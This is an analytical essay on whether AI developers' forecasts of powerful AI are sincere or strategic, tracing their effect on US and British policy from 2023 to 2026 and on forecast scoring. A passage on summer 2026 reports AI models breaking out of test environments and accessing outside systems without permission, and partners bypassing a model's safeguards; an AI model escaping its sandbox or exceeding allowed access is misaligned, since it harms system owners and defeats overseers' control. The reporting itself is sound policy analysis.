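Critics of the industry disagree about the direction too. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) likewise predicts that AI companies will oppose some rules to protect future profits. David Sacks makes the opposite accusation against Anthropic, discussed below. Both views could be right about different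 companies, or about the same company on different rules. In 2025, Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, which would hurt its Chinese competitors, while retreating from its earlier request for compulsory tests of its own models.

### Opposed advisers and costly actions

A regulator can also ask more than one adviser. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who speak in turn. In the model, consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. When their biases are opposed, a debate that allows rebuttal can lead them to reveal everything they know.

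On November 30, 2026, Amodei and Altman each published proposals for limits on AI, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) suggested that maybe people should believe them. If the three companies want the same thing, three warnings are little better evidence than one. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more they used to disagree. Altman called pre-release approval "disastrous" in 2025 and was still lobbying against it in June 2026, so officials can learn more from his shift towards limits than from Amodei's November essay, unless OpenAI's interests had also shifted. The June argument between Amodei and Altman over a government veto was probably more useful to Congress than their agreement in November, because each man ran a frontier developer and had a reason to expose weak points in the other's case. A sceptic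 outside the industry can supply the opposing bias but can't see the unreleased models.

A speaker can sometimes communicate more credibly by giving up money than by words alone. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, analyses an extension by the economists Austen-Smith and Banks in which a speaker can also visibly destroy some of its own money, which widens the range of things it can credibly communicate. A developer could do something similar by delaying a model. Suppose that the delay costs the company C and that being believed by lawmakers is worth G. An insincere company delays only if G is more than C. A sincere company also values the safety it gains, S, so it delays if G + S is more than C. A delay therefore distinguishes the two only when C is between G and G + S.

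Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. These delays are better evidence than an essay that Anthropic believes its own forecasts. But they cost fairly little compared with what a favourable federal law would be worth, and outsiders cannot rule out an ordinary engineering reason for them. A six-month delay would be much more convincing.

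### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic posted an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

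Sacks returned to the theme after Amodei called in September 2026 for a slowdown. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He told the companies to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. In response to the November essay, he described audits and assessments as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

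People who suspect AI companies' motives disagree about whether the answer is fewer rules or rules that the companies don't write. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but supports safety talks and proposes a way to structure them. From the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, and that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

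The charge has a respectable basis in economics. Dickinson cites George Stigler's conclusion that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, and Mancur Olson's explanation that a few firms with a lot at stake organise better than a public whose members each lose a little. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a theoretical paper in favour of making companies prove that they comply, warns that such rules may raise the cost of entering the market and favour rich incumbents. A hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million per model would add 10% to the cost of a model at SB 1047's $100 million threshold but only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model.

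However, the airline-style regime Amodei proposed in June 2026 would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so most small custom models would be exempt. Sacks's objection would apply if lawmakers lowered that threshold. They may face pressure to do so, because safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

The "moat" argument also depends on which companies a speed limit applies to. A limit on only the strongest models hurts the leader because the companies behind can catch up, while a limit on how fast every company may improve helps the leader by freezing the current ranking. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models resembles a limit on the leader, but a general agreement on the pace of progress could easily become a limit on everyone.

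The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* gives a strict definition of capture by the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in which regulation consistently or repeatedly serves the industry at the public's expense "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They note that most people who allege capture make no serious effort to prove cause. By this standard the charge against Anthropic is unproven. VandeHei and Allen observe that there were no new federal laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, so at most he had attempted capture. Sacks inferred the company's intent from who would benefit, but a company could profit from the remedy whether it invented the danger or sincerely feared it.

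An old theory of regulation holds that the same law can attract both sincere and self-interested support. In its standard example, laws closing bars on Sundays suited the Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers, who sold liquor when the bars were shut. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. It means the comparison as a criticism, but the Baptists in the story were sincere, and the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drink. An AI company can sincerely believe its own warnings and also profit from the regulation they encourage.

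Studies of industry influence on AI regulation have produced mixed results. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles, all published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The press often describes such behaviour, then, but articles about those events are where one would expect to find it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is the opposite of what one would expect under the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence.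 However, the study left out reports that companies attached to their comments, which may have contained some of the technical material, and private briefings are not on the public record.

The accusation of regulatory capture can also be self-serving. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* argues that scholars have not found an objective way to identify capture, and calls for more attention to how people use the term. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capital funds the startups he says the rules would damage. If that interest is not a reason to dismiss his argument about fixed costs, then Amodei's own interest is not a reason to dismiss Amodei's forecast.

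### Slowing down without permission

Sacks's most awkward point for the companies is that no law stops any of them from slowing down. Altman partly accepted this when he said OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

The companies' best reply is that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that strong competition can lead developers to take less care in reducing risks. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, says this is because developers stand to make trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the economy, while everyone shares the harm. The same expert adds that nobody would be left to hold a company liable if its AI caused human extinction. This is a serious weakness in Sacks's preference for liability over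 approval, though liability may work well for smaller harms.

Slowing down together carries a legal risk. By September 20, a week after Constantin reported Sacks's advice to "agree not to build it", four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit may fail, but a company's lawyers would have been reckless to ignore the possibility of one beforehand. A waiver would remove that risk, but it would also protect a real cartel unless the government kept it narrow.

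Competition explains why companies ask for common rules, but it does not excuse doing nothing in the meantime. Anthropic's six-week delay in training shows that it can exercise some restraint, but its voluntary wait between models is 14 days, far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. A critic can fairly ask why the company can't wait longer on its own, and Anthropic would answer better by explaining the 14 days than by repeating that it is sincere.

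### Old beliefs and political costs

Another reply is that the developers held these views before they had companies to promote. Altman wrote in a blog post in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing accidents in AI systems, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

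This is good evidence that they did not invent the danger to influence a bill in 2025. It is weaker evidence about their dates, which they could have adjusted since, and about the particular rules they request. It also suggests how their forecasts could be wrong without dishonesty. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to start AI companies, invest in them and work for them, so the average forecast inside a developer will tend to be earlier than the average among equally informed people outside. An official who believes these people are sincere could still have good reason to assume somewhat later dates.

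Anthropic's stance has also hurt it politically. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that Sacks's attack followed months of growing frustration. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for those who want AI to move faster. Anthropic sold models to the government and depended on its chip policy, so it had plenty to lose by annoying officials. It could have avoided much of the trouble by endorsing light regulation.

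Anthropic did try to limit the political damage. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within a week, Amodei had rebutted the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The company also assured the administration that its AI was not "woke" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). It did not give up its position on regulation. The quarrel is moderately good evidence of sincerity, but a reputation for principle also helps Anthropic's sales and recruiting, which weakens that evidence.

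### Telling sincere forecasts from strategic ones

A strategic forecaster has reason to tell different audiences different things. Wolitzky notes that a speaker who would exaggerate to one listener and understate to another may be credible when both are listening, because a lie that helps with one would hurt with the other. A date that a company gives in the same words to investors, customers and legislators therefore deserves more trust than one it gives only at a hearing. Clark's answers to Congress in June 2025 look careless rather than strategic, since he gave two members of the same committee very different dates within minutes, which a strategist would be unlikely to do in public.

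Timing can also help distinguish sincere forecasts, which should change when evidence about AI changes, from strategic ones, which should change when a bill or share sale is approaching. New evidence and such events often coincide, which makes single cases hard to judge, but an outsider can look for forecasts that changed in ways inconvenient for the company. Hassabis moved his forecast dates closer over ten years as AI improved, while Meta's public position changed abruptly in the middle of a recruiting drive.

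Lawmakers could also test whether a developer is seeking regulatory capture by offering a rule without the commercial advantage. They could make large developers pay for safety testing and give it free to small ones, or exempt smaller companies until they reach the frontier. A developer that mainly fears the danger should accept such a rule, while one that mainly wants to keep out competitors should lose interest or find objections. Hassabis's proposal that the industry fund a regulator would partly do this, depending on how the industry divides the cost.

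The most direct evidence is what people inside the companies say when they are not trying to persuade anyone. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think it would now be unsafe to release their companies' strongest models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees would probably lose money if their companies took the advice. The account is secondhand and includes no count of these employees, but it is hard to see what a company would gain by having its staff say this about products it hopes to sell.

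## What governments did with the forecasts

Between 2023 and 2026, American developers forecast ever closer dates for the arrival of powerful AI, while the federal government moved from compulsory reporting on frontier models to voluntary agreements. The closer forecasts therefore do not appear to have led directly to stricter federal rules, though they may have influenced policy indirectly.

### How to tell whether a forecast mattered

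The order of events is the simplest evidence, because a policy that officials announced before a forecast cannot have come from it. If an official text uses a phrase that only companies had been using, the phrase probably came from them. An outsider can also compare what a developer requested with what it got.

All of this evidence can mislead if the government would have done the same thing without the forecast. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a forecast swayed a government, and that a swayed government grants the developer's request 90% of the time. If an unswayed government would grant it 60% of the time, perhaps because the whole industry was asking, seeing the request granted raises the observer's estimate only to 39%. If an unswayed government would grant it 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 79%. A granted request is therefore much better evidence of influence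 if the developer made it alone than if its rivals made it too.

Private influence leaves few documents, so the best evidence comes from witnesses. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts and counted how many named each channel of industry influence on American policy.

| Channel | Experts who named it, of 17 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
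| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct appeals |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research, for instance by funding it |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials can learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Winning deference through prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage |

Forecasts best fit the channel in the top row. A senator who hears that AI may help people make biological weapons within three years is likely to ask about biological weapons at the next hearing, whatever bill results. But the counts show only how many experts thought a channel was in use, and a widely noticed channel may still change little. The interviews also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

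### The October 2023 executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, three months after Amodei and Bengio testified to the Senate. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

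The order passes the wording test in one place. It defined dangerous models to include those that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons, which is close to what Amodei had described to the senators. But the drafters left out his condition about guardrails and counted a model as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards.

The timing makes Amodei's testimony look less important. Four days before he spoke, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House on voluntary commitments that already covered testing for biological and cyber risks. Much of the rest of the executive order, on discrimination, privacy and workers, continued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. The order did not include the licensing agency Altman had proposed, which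 only Congress could have created.

Other things influenced Biden too. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. The forecasts probably helped shape the provisions on biology and large models, and had much less influence on the other provisions.

Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Developers had not pushed back their forecast dates in the meantime.

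### A veto and a vote

Developers with similar forecasts took different positions on SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024, and the legislature adopted several, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. These changes weakened the bill, and they were the clearest effect that a developer predicting advanced capabilities soon had on its text. After the amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

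In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not argue that powerful AI was far off. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. Opponents had raised nearly the opposite objection, that the bill would hurt small developers. Newsom wanted rules based on an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and asked experts to help write them.

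The veto is poor evidence that sceptical forecasts defeated the bill, though they may still have had some effect. A governor who wanted to please the industry would be unlikely to say so, and Newsom opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a lighter, disclosure-based law that Anthropic had endorsed.

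On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws, less than four weeks after Amodei's essay against the ban appeared. On timing alone, the case for influence looks stronger here.

Opposition to the ban on state AI regulation began before Amodei's essay. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the ban in mid-May. On June 3, two days before the essay, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill containing the ban, said she would have voted no had she noticed it. Her reason was that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. This was also Amodei's best argument, and she reached it without relying on a developer's forecast.

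Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the final effort to remove the ban on state AI laws, spoke about children, musicians and conservatives. Her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting singers from AI imitations. OpenAI also expected AGI soon but had asked for relief from state laws, so the shared forecast cannot explain the result. Since 99 senators voted to remove the ban, it probably would have failed without the essay.

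The administration then pursued much of the same goal by other means. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an executive order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and tied that process to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to fight such laws in court.

### Anthropic's requests and the AI Action Plan

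The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, four months after Anthropic and OpenAI sent their submissions. Anthropic welcomed the plan the same day, writing that many of its recommendations "reflect" Anthropic's response to the government's request for comment. That could mean either that the response influenced the plan or that the two agreed. Anthropic cited permitting for data centres and power, federal adoption of AI, and testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It was disappointed by the government's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China and by the plan's thin treatment of transparency.

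The Wilson Center audited the plan's 103 recommendations and found that, as of August 27, 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven, had partially implemented 54, and was still working on nine. The center could not verify the other 33 from public sources. The audit covered the government's progress on its own plan, but the findings also show what became of Anthropic's requests.

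| Anthropic's request, March 2025 | In the plan, July 2025 | On the public record by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty gigawatts of new electricity by 2027 | Faster permits for data centres and power | Sites chosen and grid funding offered, but no delivered megawatts |
| Faster adoption by federal agencies | Easier procurement | New purchasing agreements, with little evidence of better purchasing |
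| Federal testing of models | A testing role for CAISI | Published evaluations, but no sign of how agencies use them |
| Tighter chip controls, including on the H20 | Support for denying rivals computing power | No major revision of Biden's chip controls |

The first three requests were popular. OpenAI had also asked for help with energy and permits, and few companies that sell AI would oppose more government purchases. As calculated earlier, the government's agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic's forecast persuaded anyone. The request for chip controls depended most on the forecast's date, and it set Anthropic against a powerful company, Nvidia. The government moved towards Anthropic's position in April 2025, when it required licences to export the H20, and away from it in July. The forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was the same in both months, so it cannot explain the change.

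The plan also started from a different forecast. According to the Wilson Center's summary, the plan's premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and benefit for decades. That would be a reason to build data centres whether powerful AI arrived in 2027 or 2040. OpenAI's submission had described a race with China in similar terms, but it was not the source of the idea. Trump's order of January 2025, which commissioned the plan, had already made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy.

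Developers had more room to influence the details. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing for industry, advised companies to watch for agencies' requests for information under the plan, because these would give them a chance to shape the new policies.

### From Mythos to a voluntary order

The administration's position shifted in spring 2026, after Anthropic developed a model that was already alarmingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Wilson Center, citing people involved in the discussions, reports that Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March that the company's new Mythos system was an "unstoppable weapon". Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Because the warning concerned what the model could already do, it was easier to check than a claim about 2028 would have been.

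giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that in May the three companies agreed to let the government assess early versions of their models before release, with CAISI leading the evaluations. Trump then invited the companies' chiefs to Washington on May 21 to watch him sign an executive order. Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026) described the order as "prompted by mounting cybersecurity fears" and said a voluntary framework was expected, under which companies would share new models with the government 90 days before release.

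Trump postponed the ceremony because he had doubts about the policy. He signed an order less than two weeks later, on June 2 (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). In the signed version, testing remained voluntary and could last up to 30 days, a third of the time Axios had expected. That month, Altman was urging Congress to keep testing voluntary.

*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the order, presents it as part of a record of removing rules that began with the repeal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and included the order against state AI laws. On security, it cites a national cyber strategy.

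One measure that June was compulsory. After Anthropic's partners reported ways to bypass the model's safeguards, the administration used a temporary export control to limit access to it for people outside the United States, according to the Wilson Center. Officials were responding to a specific weakness in one model. In the previous year, no general forecast had led to a binding federal rule on a developer's model.

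The details of the voluntary testing took two more months to settle. On August 4 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to a framework that the administration did not plan to publish. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy. They had reason to be, since a company that was not at the meeting could not easily find out which models the framework covered. The developers' influence is also hard to trace, because there is no published text to compare with their requests.

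### The letter, the essay and the "conspiracy"

The employees who signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government for an international effort on pacing. Most of their employers had not yet publicly requested one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause.

During the same summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI in early September.

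Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12. VandeHei and Allen recount that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed its general direction. This was unusual evidence for officials because the heads of four competing companies were all asking for restraint.

Trump responded on September 14 in three social media posts. In *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026), Edelson quotes him as denouncing a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI — wins!" and said that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

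Trump also relied on a forecast. He accepted the claim that the first country to develop powerful AI would win everything, but rejected the claim that the technology might escape control. OpenAI had come close to making the first claim in 2025, and Anthropic had used it to argue for chip controls. The evidence did not require him to accept one and reject the other, but only the first fit what his administration already wanted. A developer that makes both claims to a government should expect it to accept the more convenient one.

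Congress did little. House Democrats met in private to discuss AI and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing, but Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, ABC News reported. Republican Senator Rick Scott noted that Congress had not passed a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, who in 2023 had warned LeCun's panel about Congress's failure on social media, said lawmakers "never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". If Warner is right that Congress waits for the event itself, a better forecast would probably not have led it to act.

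### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not superintelligence in the usual sense, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

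The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

| Layer | Who does it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's developers and operators | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
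| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the company's board | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports |

Under the accord, reports go to the company's own directors, much as they do when large companies check their accounts, and the directors can decide that a problem is tolerable. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures will one day become law, and commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards.

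Amodei's September essay had asked for embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of progress and eventually an agreement with authoritarian states. The accord's outside evaluators come near the first request, though an auditor can work from outside with far less access than an employee has. The accord includes neither of the other two. Altman had already asked the Senate for outside audits in 2023, so by the arithmetic above, their inclusion is weak evidence that Amodei's essay changed the text.

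The ban on models that hack other systems is easier to trace. Mascellino connects it to the summer's disclosures from three of the signatories. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) likewise treats the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

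The White House and leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered self-regulation a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions open.

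The July letter's signers and Amodei had both wanted the government to pursue cooperation with China on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had refused, even after progress at his summit with Xi Jinping.

### Which causes did the work

The 2026 record in the United States is dense enough to compare what set off each step with what followed.

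| Date | What companies or their models did | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | Anthropic warned of Mythos, then announced it | Planned an order on testing |
| June | Partners found ways round the model's safeguards | Signed a voluntary testing order and restricted foreign access |
| July–August | Employees asked for international pacing; models broke into outside systems | Agreed an unpublished testing framework |
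| September 12 | Amodei called for a slowdown, and rivals agreed | Trump called it a "conspiracy" |
| September 29 | Six companies agreed to police themselves | Signed the accord, with no penalties |
| November 30 | Amodei and Altman proposed limits, and Hassabis endorsed a global pact | Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" |

The demonstrated cyber capability is the most likely cause of the June order. Officials acted within about two months of Mythos, after nearly three years of warnings that gave dates had passed without a federal law. Axios reported that cyber fears were the motive. The incidents best explain the timing of the September accord and its language on hacking. Unlike forecasts, they also gave Hawley actual events to investigate.

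The election's influence is harder to judge. Edelson described fear of AI as a burning issue in the midterm campaign, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia was calling for sweeping action in his re-election campaign. Five weeks before the vote, Trump had an obvious interest in being seen to do something about the summer's break-ins. That may explain why he held the ceremony, but he had opposed binding rules well before the campaign, so the election cannot explain why his response was so light.

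The forecasts therefore mattered less than either the companies or their critics suppose. If they had been decisive, Washington's strongest response should have come in September, when the heads of four competing companies agreed, or in November, when they were more specific. It came in neither month, and Congress had still passed no law by early December. In November Amodei had asked for a government power to block training or releases. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, had said that "there is no path forward without regulation".

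But demonstrations and forecasts are hard to separate completely. Officials could read Mythos as the start of a trend partly because developers had been predicting such a model since 2023. An isolated hacking tool would have alarmed the security agencies but might not have brought biological and chemical risks into the September accord. CAISI is also a product of the earlier period. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name, so in 2026 the government had a body that could test the companies' models.

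### Britain, where the forecasts were welcome

The British government was, by comparison, much friendlier to the developers' warnings. Its March 2023 white paper proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation. On May 24 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, and the statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later he announced a global summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

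The British government's wording points fairly clearly to industry influence. Sunak had promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, a month before the meeting, so the meeting did not produce the money. In September the government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, adopting the industry's word. Four companies had founded a Frontier Model Forum in July. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute, which tests developers' models. Sunak had other reasons to want a summit, including a role for Britain after Brexit, but they do not explain why it concentrated on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models.

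Even so, Britain passed no law in response to the forecasts. Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but had not passed them by late 2026. The institute meanwhile worked with CAISI on a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Wilson Center counts this work among the better results of the American plan.

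On November 30, 2026, the day Amodei and Altman published their proposals, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Hassabis endorsed it. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated British AI bill, but *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted the international principles first.

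## How past forecasts turned out

Officials in Washington reacted more to what models had done than to what developers predicted. An official deciding how much weight to give the next prediction can check how earlier ones turned out, most fairly by scoring them for accuracy.

### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a score for weather forecasts that forecasters of all kinds now use. Let f be the probability the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

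(f − o)²

and lower is better. A 70% forecast of something that does not happen scores 0.49, and a 20% forecast of it scores 0.04. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than admitting ignorance.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a developer gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose it privately thinks there is a 30% chance that a capability will arrive next year. If it says 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it says 70% to get a legislature's attention, its expected score is 0.37. Regular public scoring would therefore penalise exaggeration that otherwise has no consequences for the developer. A fair judgement needs many forecasts, because events with a 20% chance still happen a fifth of the time.

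Forecasts made in words can't be scored this way. "Could" fits both 10% and 60%. If the event doesn't happen, a 10% forecast has a squared error of 0.01 and a 60% forecast has one of 0.36, and a company that never gave a number can claim afterwards that it meant the lower one. A forecast without a date, like Altman's about AGI, can never be proved wrong, and one that doesn't define its terms can be true under one definition and false under another.

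### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. It was unclear whether he meant the world's code or Anthropic's.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, interpreted the forecast that AI would write 90% of code more favorably, as applying only to Anthropic. About seven months after the forecast, its best estimate was that AI wrote roughly half the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would have been closer to 90% if it counted all useful code, including scripts run only once.

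Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered "on many teams". Journalists mostly reported the first answer. Redwood Research was more troubled by this than by the forecast. It took "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance within six months, which would give a Brier score of 0.42.

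The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. By September, Kokotajlo was telling the Senate that AI wrote almost all the code at the leading companies. Amodei's forecast therefore came roughly true inside the laboratories, but took three or four times as long as he had said. Fortune (2026) reported in January that many other software companies gave much lower figures, and that Microsoft's had been about 30% in April 2025.

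Even a correct forecast that AI would write 90% of code would have been less informative to a legislator than it seemed. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote that share of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

### Biological weapons, two years on

Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons was for the period from July 2025 to July 2026. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had the ability, but it could no longer rule it out.

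That is a respectable result for a forecast many people thought alarmist, but Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself. OpenAI, a rival, provided some corroboration when it raised its own models' rating for these weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. However, in June 2026, with a month left in his forecast window, Amodei wrote that serious biological risks might follow soon, which fits poorly with the idea that they had already arrived.

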